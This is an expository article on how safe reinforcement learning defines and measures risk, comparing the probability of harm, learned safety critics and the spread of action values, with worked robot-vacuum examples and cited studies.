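# Measuring risk in reinforcement learning agents: uncertainty versus the chance of harm

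## The agent, its action values and six test situations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Engineers have tried it in robotics, autonomous driving, medicine and finance, where a wrong action can injure a person, wreck a machine or lose a lot of money. The field of safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such harm, and many of its methods assign a number to each situation the agent meets. When the number is high, the method intervenes, for example by blocking an action or calling in a human operator. Designers usually call this number "risk", but they calculate it in different ways. Some estimate the probability of a bad outcome. Others measure how far apart the agent's valuations of its options are, or how poorly the agent knows its surroundings. A risk of 0.8 can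 therefore mean different things in two systems.

### States, actions and values

A robot vacuum cleaner working on an upstairs landing is a simple example of a reinforcement learning agent. Its state is everything about the present that affects what happens next: its position, its battery charge and which patches of floor are still dirty. In each state the robot can choose among a few actions, such as driving forward or turning back. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, a single number set by rules its designers fixed beforehand, perhaps +1 for each clean patch and −50 for falling down the stairs. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, in this case one cleaning round.

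The return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode. Designers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step from now contributes about −19 to the return instead of −50. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

The same action in the same state can bring different returns, depending on whether a wheel slips. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected (average) return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

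Suppose the robot reaches the strip of floor beside the top stair. If it drives forward, it has a 0.9 probability of cleaning the strip and finishing the round with a return of 8, and a 0.1 probability of slipping, which gives a return of −50. The action value of driving forward is therefore 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−50) = 2.2. Turning back leaves the strip dirty but always gives a return of 5. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, turns back. If the designers reduce the penalty for a fall so that a slip gives a return of −10, the value of driving forward rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2. The greedy agent then drives forward, although the floor is just as slippery as before. An action value combines the probability of each outcome with the return the designers assigned to it, so nobody can recover the probability from the value alone.

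The agent also has to learn these values. It can average the returns it has received after taking an action in a state or, when there are too many states to list, fit a neural network to its experience. The average converges to the true value with enough visits to a state, but the agent's estimates may be badly wrong in states it has rarely or never seen. Each state therefore has two sets of action values, the true ones and the agent's estimates, and a monitor that uses the agent's values has access only to the estimates.

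### Randomness and lack of knowledge

A return can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent does not know how the world works (epistemic uncertainty). *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent for arcade games whose designer does not know in advance which game it will face. The agent's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric, because even an agent that knows the game perfectly cannot predict it.

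A biased coin puts both into one example, which *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses to separate them. The agent has to learn p, the probability of heads, from flips. If it starts with every value of p equally plausible and sees 5 heads in 10 flips, its estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips the standard deviation is about 0.016. The next flip is as hard to call as the first one was. (The paper also uses "risk" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty, a usage that has little to do with the probability of harm.)

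Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model one adopts. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. From that observer's standpoint, part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

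Standard definitions add that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this holds only for the right data. In its construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. A million more examples from the first region leave the hidden bit exactly as uncertain as before, while a single observation from the second reveals it. The construction is artificial, but a similar result holds in a noisier version where a small fraction of the examples comes from the second region. There, n examples still reduce the uncertainty very little unless that fraction is at least about 1/n. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner that keeps to the middle of the landing may learn nothing about the top stair from more hours there, and the one observation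 that would resolve its uncertainty could be a fall.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues go further, objecting that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities each, and that discussions repeatedly confuse a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. They prefer to start from the decision being made and its associated loss. The terms are too well established to drop, and they are useful as long as each measure comes with its own formula. The second objection matters more for safety, because an agent can have no uncertainty by its own measure and still be wrong.

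### Three questions under one word

In everyday speech, a risk is any situation in which something bad may happen. The common technical meanings that Hansson (2004) lists in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* include the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation value, which is the event's severity weighted by its probability. Research on reinforcement learning uses the word for at least three different questions.

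One question about risk is how likely harm is, measured as the probability that an agent with a given policy enters an error state (a state that counts as harm) within a given time. Another is how much the next choice matters, measured as the difference in return between choosing well and choosing badly. The third is how little the agent knows about the consequences of its actions or about the state it is in.

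The answers can easily differ. When the robot vacuum cleaner is beside the top stair of a landing it has mapped well, its next move matters a great deal, but it is in almost no danger if it reliably turns back. Once it has tipped over the edge, harm is practically certain and its choices no longer matter. In an unfamiliar bungalow with no stairs, it has almost no information about its surroundings, but there is nowhere for it to fall.

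García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, listed what researchers had treated as risk. The list includes the variance of the return, its worst possible value and limits on its expected value. It also includes error states, fatal transitions, states the agent does not know, and the loss of ergodicity, meaning that the agent can no longer get back to where it was. Other entries are the temporal-difference error (the mismatch between the agent's successive predictions of the return), action values that lie close together, and the confidence of the agent or of a teacher who advises it. In several systems, risk is whatever a human supervisor considers risky. They note that methods with such different aims produce different "safe" policies, and that this variety makes a common benchmark hard to design.

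A grid world that the survey takes from earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki shows how much the choice of risk measure can matter. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. An error state carries no penalty, but it ends the episode. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance of return than one that heads for the goals, because it consistently earns 0. All policies also share the same worst case. A designer who equated risk with variance or with the worst case would therefore not consider the policy that heads for the error states riskier.

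Researchers have not since converged on one definition of risk. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022, found no general definition and proposed their own. It divides risk into three types, which are similar to the three questions. In a domain risk, chance alone can make an action turn out worse than it might have. In a policy risk, the agent picks one action although another could have brought more reward. An exploration risk is an undesirable transition that the agent has not explored enough to know about. The papers contained 178 specific dangers, such as holes in the floor, collisions and trading losses. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues classed 90 of them as purely epistemic, meaning that an agent with enough knowledge could avoid them, and the other 88 as both epistemic and aleatoric. *Deep Reinforcement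 Learning* (2026) warns that treating safety as a single concept is a common mistake. It distinguishes, among others, a small probability of violation, a guarantee of never leaving a safe set, and safety while the agent is still learning.

### The six situations

A small worked example allows an exact comparison of the measures. In each of six situations, the agent takes one of two actions and the episode ends. A safe finish returns +10, and a fall, which is the harm, returns −100. There is no discounting. The agent is greedy, meaning it takes the action it values more. If it values both equally, it may take either, which doesn't affect the results because the two actions then have the same true outcome probabilities.

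- **Edge.** One action is safe and the other fatal. The agent knows which is which.
- **Coin.** Either action ends in a fall with probability 0.5. The agent knows the odds, and nothing it could observe would improve on them.
- **New.** The agent has never been here. Both actions are in fact safe, but the agent has two models of the world, to which it gives equal weight. One model predicts +10 for both actions, the other −100 for both.
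- **Trap.** The agent knows this state well. Both actions end in a fall.
- **Disguised.** The state looks like a familiar and safe one, so the agent expects +10 from either action. Both end in a fall.
- **Safe.** The state is familiar and both actions are safe.

| Situation | True result of the two actions | What the agent expects | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | one +10, the other −100 | one +10, the other −100 | 0 |
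| Coin | +10 or −100 at even odds, for both | +10 or −100 at even odds, for both | 0.5 |
| New | +10 for both | +10 for both (one model) or −100 for both (the other) | 0 |
| Trap | −100 for both | −100 for both | 1 |
| Disguised | −100 for both | +10 for both | 1 |
| Safe | +10 for both | +10 for both | 0 |

The following sections compute each measure for all six situations and compare the result with the last column. That column describes the world and the agent's policy together, regardless of what the agent believes.

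The chance of harm in Edge is zero because the agent is greedy. Many agents in training are instead ε-greedy, which means they take a random action with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent in Edge picks at random one time in ten, half of those picks are fatal, and the chance of harm rises to 0.05. The chance of harm depends on the policy as well as the situation, so a figure for it means little unless the policy is known.

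An agent that keeps only averages cannot distinguish Coin from New. In both situations, its expected return for every action is −45, the average of +10 and −100. In Coin, the average is over random outcomes in the environment, so more experience will not change it. In New, the agent is averaging over different models of the environment because it doesn't know which is right. A single attempt would return +10 and rule out the pessimistic model, but the agent cannot know beforehand that the attempt is harmless.

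Under the definitions that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues propose, Trap involves no risk, even though the agent falls every time. There is no domain risk because the result is certain, no policy risk because no better action is available, and no exploration risk because the agent knows the state well. On their scheme, the fault must lie in an earlier state, where another choice would have kept the agent out of the trap. A monitor that checks only the current state would miss that fault once the agent is in the trap.

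Disguised and Safe differ only in the world outside the agent. The agent has the same action values in both, and both are equally familiar to it. Any measure based only on action values and familiarity must therefore give both situations the same number, although the agent is certain to fall in Disguised and certain to finish safely in Safe.

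## The chance of future harm: definition and estimation

In the six situations, an episode lasts one step, so the reader can take the chance of harm directly from the description. Longer episodes need a formula because the agent may pass through many harmless states before it reaches a harmful one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines the risk of a state under a policy, without reference to rewards, as the probability that an agent starting in that state and following that policy enters an error state.

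Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, had already defined risk this way and contrasted this definition with the usual one at the time, the variance of the return. The goal in both papers is to find policies that earn a high return while keeping the risk below a user-set limit.

### The recursion and a small example

Write ρ(s) for the risk of state s under a fixed policy π. An error state has ρ = 1. A state in which the episode ends normally has ρ = 0. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, who adopt these definitions, count damage to the agent and damage to anything or anyone else alike. For every other state, the risk is the average of the risks of the states that may come next:

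ρ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.

Take the robot vacuum cleaner on its landing again. From the middle of the landing, its policy sends it to the charging dock half the time, which ends the episode safely, and to the strip beside the stairs the other half. On the strip it falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the middle. With m for the risk in the middle and e for the risk on the strip, the recursion gives two equations:

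m = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5e

e = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9m

Substituting the first into the second gives e = 0.1 + 0.45e, so e is about 0.18 and m about 0.09. These risks are higher than the probability of falling on the next step, which is 0.1 on the strip and 0 in the middle, because the robot may visit the strip several times before it docks.

Geibel and Wysotzki also show that this probability is an expected return. Suppose the agent receives a signal of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step, without discounting. The episode ends at the error state, so the total is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, and its expected value is the probability of harm. Any algorithm that can learn action values can therefore learn risk by using this signal in place of rewards. If the episode continued after an error state, the total would count every entry into an error state and could exceed 1.

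The recursion does not always have a unique solution. If a policy can send the robot round a loop forever, so that it neither docks nor falls, the equations for the states in the loop reduce to ρ = ρ, which any number satisfies. The true probability is the smallest non-negative solution, which here is 0. A learning algorithm that starts with a wrong value for these states receives nothing that would correct it.

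### Policy, horizon and information

A risk figure applies to only one policy, as the greedy and ε-greedy agents in Edge illustrate. On the landing, a policy that docks 80% of the time instead of 50% lowers the risk in the middle from 0.09 to 0.024, although the strip is just as slippery. The policy must include everything that influences the actions, including a monitor that blocks some of them or an operator who takes over, so a figure measured with an operator standing by does not apply when the operator is absent.

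The chance of harm also depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is measured. If an agent that has come to no harm so far has a 0.001 probability of harm at each step, its probability of harm within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Over an unlimited horizon, any constant rate of harm above zero gives a probability of 1, so the undiscounted figure is useless for a machine that runs without a natural end unless a period is specified. The recursion needs only a small change to include a horizon. The risk within h steps is the average, over the possible next states, of their risk within h − 1 steps, and the risk within zero steps is 1 in an error state and 0 elsewhere. From the middle of the landing, the risk is 0.05 within two steps and 0.09 with no limit.

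Third, the probability of harm depends on the information it is conditioned on. Suppose the floor is wet one day in five, and the robot slips on half its crossings of the strip on wet days and never on dry days. An observer who does not know whether the floor is wet should put the probability of a slip at the next crossing at 0.1, while an observer with a moisture reading should put it at 0.5 if the floor is wet and 0 if it is dry. Both estimates are correct given what each observer knows. If the robot gets the moisture sensor, it can avoid the strip on wet days and never slip, but then its policy has changed as well as the available information.

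### Which event counts as harm

Papers on safe reinforcement learning also disagree about which event counts as harm. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found papers that represent danger with error states, cost functions or the randomness of the environment, and they accept that what counts as a risk factor in a given application is partly subjective.

One advantage of labelling error states is that people can recognise them. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, argue that engineers can rarely list in advance all the conditions that will make a robot fall, but can easily tell that it has fallen. However, the label doesn't record how severe the harm is. If a scratched casing and a broken leg both count as error states, they add equally to the chance of harm, so a designer who cares about the difference needs separate labels with separate limits.

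In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) use the reward instead. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. They test this on a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel produces more power but also more "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The reward threshold is −1. At each step, the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05.

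Suppose the turbine reaches a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 3. By Hans and colleagues' formula, the reward for arriving there is about 2.9, well above the best policy's average of 1.17. If the controller cuts the fuel at once and keeps cutting, the next three rewards are about 1.9, 0 and −3.6. No other sequence of actions avoids the threshold either. The chance of harm in that state is therefore 1 under every policy, even though the current reward is high.

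When harm is defined by a threshold, its measured chance also depends on how the designers set the reward. If they cut the penalty for falling downstairs from −50 to −10, a fall no longer crosses a threshold of −30, so the measured chance of harm drops even though the robot falls as often as before.

Harm can also mean being worse off than under some alternative. The formal accounts of counterfactual harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson and by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern start from this kind of comparison. The three definitions differ in the following case. A pipe has burst on the landing, and if the vacuum cleaner stays there, the water will ruin it, for a return of −50. Instead, the vacuum cleaner drives over the edge of the stairs. With probability 0.7 it lands on carpet, for a return of −20, and with probability 0.3 it breaks, for a return of −50.

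- If harm is the labelled event of falling, its chance is 1.
- If harm is a return below −30, its chance is 0.3.
- If harm is ending up worse off than by staying put, its chance is 0.

The last figure depends on which alternative is used for comparison. If the alternative is that the owner carries the robot to safety, for a return of 0, then driving over the edge is certain to leave the robot worse off, and the chance of harm becomes 1.

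### How a safety critic learns from violations

Solving the recursion exactly requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown for a physical robot. A safety critic is a learned substitute for the exact solution, normally a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a score between 0 and 1. For most safety critics, the harmful event is reaching a state labelled as an error.

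Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". It trains the critic on recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, the action a, the next state s′ and a next action a′. For every step it computes a target:

target = 1 if s is an error state, otherwise γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q(s′, a′) is the score that a slightly older copy of the critic gives to the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor for safety, separate from the one for rewards. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its score and the target. After the first recorded fall, only the last action before the fall gets a high target. Once that action's score has risen, the action before it gets a higher target too, so the effect of the violation label spreads back through the episode. If an action only sometimes leads to a fall, its score settles at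 an average weighted by how often each outcome happens.

The agent first practises in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and then learns a harder task using the critic to filter its actions. The filter blocks any action whose score is above a threshold, 0.1 by default. If all the sampled actions score above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

The critic's scores are a practical compromise and do not strictly describe the agent's policy either with or without the filter. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, and a critic that learns from all of that experience will rate even careful actions as dangerous, because reckless ones followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with the filter switched on. But when they compute the targets, they draw the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy, since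 at the start the filter would reject most safe actions. The scores are then used on a new task, where the agent follows yet another policy.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic with the same recursion but uses it to choose which of two policies acts. The task policy pursues the task, and the recovery policy learns to lower the critic's score. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic learns from the behaviour of the combined system, so its score reflects the recovery policy's future interventions. A low score beside a drop may mean that the task policy is careful there or that the recovery policy is good at pulling back.

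### What discounting does to the score

Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. both describe the critic's output as a discounted probability of future violation. Thananjeyan et al. note that the output equals the probability of a future violation if γ = 1 and the episode ends at the violation. With a smaller γ, a violation k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ, so the output is lower than the probability.

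The gap between the score and the chance of harm is large at ordinary settings of γ. With γ = 0.95, harm certain to happen in ten steps scores 0.60, and harm certain to happen in fifty steps scores 0.08. With γ = 0.7, the default in SQRL, certain harm in ten steps scores 0.03. In the middle of the landing, where the risk is 0.09, the score is 0.076 with γ = 0.95 and 0.031 with γ = 0.7.

The discounted score is also a probability, but of a different event. If an unrelated lottery ended the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step, the score would be the probability that the violation happens before the lottery stops the agent. The agent would survive the lottery for 19 steps on average with γ = 0.95, and for little more than two with γ = 0.7. Few designers would deliberately choose so short a horizon. Srinivasan and colleagues include the discount to limit how far back the failure signal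 travels, and they tune it together with the threshold for good performance in pre-training. Keeping γ below 1 also ensures that the recursion has exactly one solution, even when the agent can return to earlier states.

Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot undo the discounting, because discounting can rank a smaller danger above a larger one. With γ = 0.95, a 10% chance of harm on the next step scores 0.095, while certain harm in fifty steps scores only 0.08. The score also understates steady low-level danger. The agent with a 0.001 probability of harm per step has a constant score of about 0.02, although its probability of coming to harm within 1,000 steps is 0.63.

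Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the threshold controls how much danger the agent accepts. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements. The agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with 0.2, so the threshold clearly affects how much danger it accepts. The threshold does not cap the probability of failure, though they describe 0.2 that way, because the score discounts later failures. At the discount of 0.65 that they list for this task, a certain fall four steps away scores 0.18, which is within the 0.2 threshold.

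Discounting may only delay an intervention rather than prevent it, because the filter checks the score again at every step. If it allows an action four steps before a fall, the critic may still block the next one. Whether the delay is harmless depends on the system. With SQRL's default settings, the alarm for a certain violation comes at most six steps ahead, since 0.7⁶ is 0.118 and 0.7⁷ is 0.082. A slow walking robot may need only two steps to steady itself. For the turbine at a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 3, damage is already unavoidable three steps before it happens, and a heavier machine could reach that point much earlier.

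Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that a filtered policy stays below the threshold, but the guarantee covers only the discounted score. For the proof, though not for their experiments, they assume a perfectly accurate critic, pre-training data that cover everything the agent later encounters, and a safe action in every safe state.

### How accurate learned critics are

In those experiments, the filtered agent fell in about 1% of cases on the lava task. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while it learned to run faster, roughly a third as often as without the critic. These counts measure the whole system, so the critic's accuracy needs to be tested separately. A filter can prevent many accidents even with crude scores, and a good recovery manoeuvre can make up for a late alarm.

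Such a test is easiest where the right answer is known. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares several learned critics with the exact solution for a double integrator, a control problem in which the controller sets a moving point's acceleration. Under the safest policy, every state from which the point can avoid a violation should score 0. A critic trained with SQRL's rule identified most of the safe states, but how well it separated safe from unsafe states depended heavily on the threshold. The comparison relies on plots of the learned values and covers one very simple system.

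More recent figures come from robots that work from camera images. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, propose a critic that also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, and they trained an SQRL-style critic for comparison. They tested both on whole runs, asking whether the critic raised an alarm in runs that led to a violation and stayed silent in the others. The balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates, so a critic that guesses at random gets 0.5. For the SQRL-style critic they report:

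| Task | Conditions as in training | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the middle block out of a stack (simulated) | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Carry a nut to a peg and fit it (simulated) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Plug in a USB connector (real robot) | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The changes in conditions were modest, such as a different cable layout or extra objects in view. On the nut task, the critic did little better than chance even without these changes, raising an alarm in 23% of the runs that led to a violation and 19% of those that did not. Shithil and Liu call this the hardest setting because the robot can fail while it grasps, carries or fits the nut.

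Even so, a learner with recovery triggered by this critic had 358 unsafe events during training on the nut task, compared with 450 for a learner with no safety layer. Since the critic could hardly distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones, much of the reduction may be due to the recovery policy, which had learned from human demonstrations. A drop in unsafe events is therefore weak evidence that a critic's scores are accurate.

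Shithil and Liu had more reason to tune their own critic than SQRL's, so the figures for SQRL may be somewhat too low. Three tasks are also a small sample. Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, so a critic could do well on this measure whether a score of 0.3 corresponded to harm in 3% of cases or in 80%. Only a calibration test would reveal the difference.

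### The true probability and the agent's estimate

A critic's estimate for the current state can be wrong even with the right policy, no discounting and a great deal of data. In Disguised, the agent estimates the chance of harm as 0, but the true chance is 1.

Now suppose that one in a hundred of the states that look like this one to the agent is Disguised and the others are Safe. The probability of a fall given everything the agent can observe is then 0.01. More visits would move the agent's estimate from 0 towards 0.01, but never to 1, and the agent would fall once per hundred visits on average. An estimate of 0.01 would be correct on average over these states but would give no warning in the Disguised ones. To estimate 1 there, the agent would need a sensor that distinguishes Disguised states from Safe ones.

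The table sets the true chance of harm beside the estimate that follows from the agent's own beliefs in each situation.

| Situation | True chance, greedy agent | True chance, 10% random actions | Greedy agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is correct in four situations and wrong in New and Disguised. In New, the 0.5 is only an average over the agent's two models. A critic that outputs a single number gives the same output in New as in Coin, where 0.5 is exactly right.

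## Spread across actions: confidence, stakes or danger

A safety critic can learn only from recorded violations, and some agents have none. But any agent that learns action values can measure the action spread, which is how much those values differ within one state. The spread is wide beside the top stair, where the vacuum cleaner's action values are 5 for turning back and 2.2 for driving forward, and narrow in the middle of an empty room, where every direction has about the same value. The spread takes almost no computation, and several research groups use it to decide when an agent needs advice or supervision. They disagree about whether a wide spread indicates confidence, high stakes or danger.

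### How to measure the spread

The simplest version is the range, the highest action value minus the lowest:

range(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The range ignores all the values in between. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, therefore also tried the variance, which is the average squared distance of the action values from their mean:

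variance(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ (Q(s, a) − Q̄(s))²

Here |A| is the number of actions and Q̄(s) is the mean of their values. The mean absolute deviation instead averages the distances from that mean without squaring them, so extreme values carry less weight. Taylor and colleagues call the variance a natural way to express the inherent risk of a decision, but they tested it only for deciding when to advise a learner. In Pac-Man, neither the variance nor the mean absolute deviation did significantly better than the range.

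*The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2018) also starts from the variance. It defines the criticality of a state, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much the choice of action influences the return, and treats it as proportional to the variance of the action values under the best possible policy.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use two other formulas. One subtracts the average action value from the highest, which gives the expected loss from a single random action. The other is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy divides its probability among the actions:

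H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

The entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all of them equally often, so a low entropy marks a critical state. Ordinary training can produce a policy that never varies its action in any state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise its return plus α times its entropy, where α sets the weight on entropy. Such an agent acts at random where doing so loses little return. Huang and colleagues still found action values more reliable than entropy, because training can raise the entropy without making the agent's behaviour more varied, for instance by varying commands that the environment cuts off at the same limit.

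The formulas can give conflicting results. Suppose the robot can move in ten directions. On a balcony with one gap in the railing, nine directions return +10 and one leads to a fall, which returns −100. On a narrow plank, one direction returns +10 and nine lead to a fall. The entropy here is that of a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), with α = 20. This is the best policy under Huang and colleagues' objective when an episode lasts one step.

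| Measure | Balcony (1 of 10 directions fatal) | Plank (9 of 10 directions fatal) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 110 | 110 |
| Variance | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Highest minus average | 11 | 99 |
| Entropy, in bits | 3.17 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a fall from one random move | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Unlike the other two formulas, the range, the variance and the mean absolute deviation each give the same value for the balcony as for the plank, although a random move on the plank is nine times as likely to end in a fall.

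The entropy also depends on α. In Edge, an agent with α = 20 takes the fatal action about once in 246 visits, and its entropy is 0.04 bits. With α = 50, it takes the fatal action once in ten visits, and its entropy is 0.47 bits. By this measure the state is less critical at α = 50, although the agent falls about 25 times as often.

The variance has a different weakness, which is that it can be low even when one action is disastrous. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. A sudden turn would send the car into a wall, but the variance may be low because most other actions change little. On the balcony, adding 90 harmless actions, such as beeping or switching on a lamp, would cut the variance from 1,089 to about 120, but the gap in the railing would be just as deadly.

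As a possible fix, they suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. If a careful robot takes the fatal direction on the balcony once in 1,000 visits, the weighted variance is only about 12. The variance rises as the robot falls more often, peaks at 3,025 when it falls half the time, and then drops to 0 for a robot that always falls.

### Doubt or importance

In Jeffery Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis, a student agent asks a teacher for advice when its confidence is low. Clouse estimated confidence from the range of the student's own action values. According to *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), the student asks when this range is below a threshold, because a small range suggests that it is unsure which action to take.

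Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit Clouse with the formula but apply it in the opposite way. Their teacher, an agent that has already mastered the task, can give only a limited amount of advice. It advises when the range is above a threshold, because the choice of action then makes a large difference to the return. They justify the change by noting that they compute the range from the teacher's fully learned values, whereas Clouse used the student's partly learned ones.

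If all the vacuum cleaner's action values start at 0, the range is 0 everywhere, including beside the stairs. After thousands of rounds, the range is still close to 0 in the middle of an empty room, because the robot's direction makes no difference there. A small range can therefore mean either that the robot has not yet learned which actions are better or that the actions are about equally good.

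A small range indicates doubt only if the actions really differ and a lack of experience is all that keeps their values close together. A large range doesn't necessarily indicate confidence either. Torrey and Taylor start their agents with low values, so that learning raises them. If an agent starts with −100 for both actions in Safe, tries one and adopts the result as that action's new value, its range is 110 after a single visit, even though it knows nothing about the other action, which is just as good.

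A large range of action values shows that a state is important only if the values are accurate for every action, including the bad ones that a trained agent rarely takes. The threshold for a large range must also suit the particular agent, because the range is in units of reward. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher, and the best ones in Pac-Man ran from 20 to 250. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten, the range grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, but the agent's best policy stays the same.

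In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Students generally learned slightly faster when the teacher saved its advice for important states than when it used it all at the start. They learned faster still when the teacher also knew which action the student intended and gave advice only if that action was wrong. A state's importance alone does not indicate whether the student is about to make a mistake.

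Amir and colleagues tested the opposite readings on students that had first played 100 games of Pac-Man alone. Some students asked for advice when the range of their own action values was above 50, others when it was below 30. Both groups learned faster than students without advice, and the two groups did not differ significantly, probably because a beginner makes mistakes almost everywhere, so nearly any advice helps.

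The two rules gave different results when the teacher, once called, corrected the student only in states that were important by the teacher's own values. Students that called when their range was large did about as well as students under constant supervision, and the teacher looked at 64,711 states instead of 72,382. Students that called when their range was small did worse than students that called at random half the time. Amir and colleagues explain that a small range may mean only that no available action would do much damage. The setup gave the large-range rule an advantage, though, because the teacher used the same rule to decide whether to help.

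The saving in the teacher's attention grew from about 7,700 states with 100 games of practice to about 92,000 with 300. This fits Torrey and Taylor's argument that the range becomes a better guide to importance as the values improve.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, rely on the estimated action values while the agent is still learning. Where the variance across actions is high, their agent takes the action it currently ranks best with high probability instead of exploring. This can speed up learning if the ranking is right, but otherwise the agent will repeat its mistake in states where mistakes greatly reduce the return.

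### Critical states that the agent misses

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people judge whether to trust a robot. Nobody can check what a robot would do in every possible state, so they proposed showing users only the critical ones. On a clear motorway, it hardly matters whether an autonomous car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. But if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once, and a user would want to know whether it would.

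The robot's own policy or action values determine which states appear on the list, so the list can leave out a state that a person would consider critical. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that has not learned to stop at a red light. If its action values for stopping and driving on are about equal, their spread is close to zero and the list omits the junction, even though the car may be about to cause a crash. Huang and colleagues advise the user to take control in such states.

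Their first user study tested whether people notice the omission. The 72 participants watched a policy for the game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to meet a ball. Some saw a correct set of critical states, some saw a set with one error, and some learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action trusted it much less, but those whose set lacked a critical state trusted it no less than those who saw the correct set. Participants with the incomplete set took control somewhat more often, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Even so, a user may find it harder to spot a missing state than a wrong action.

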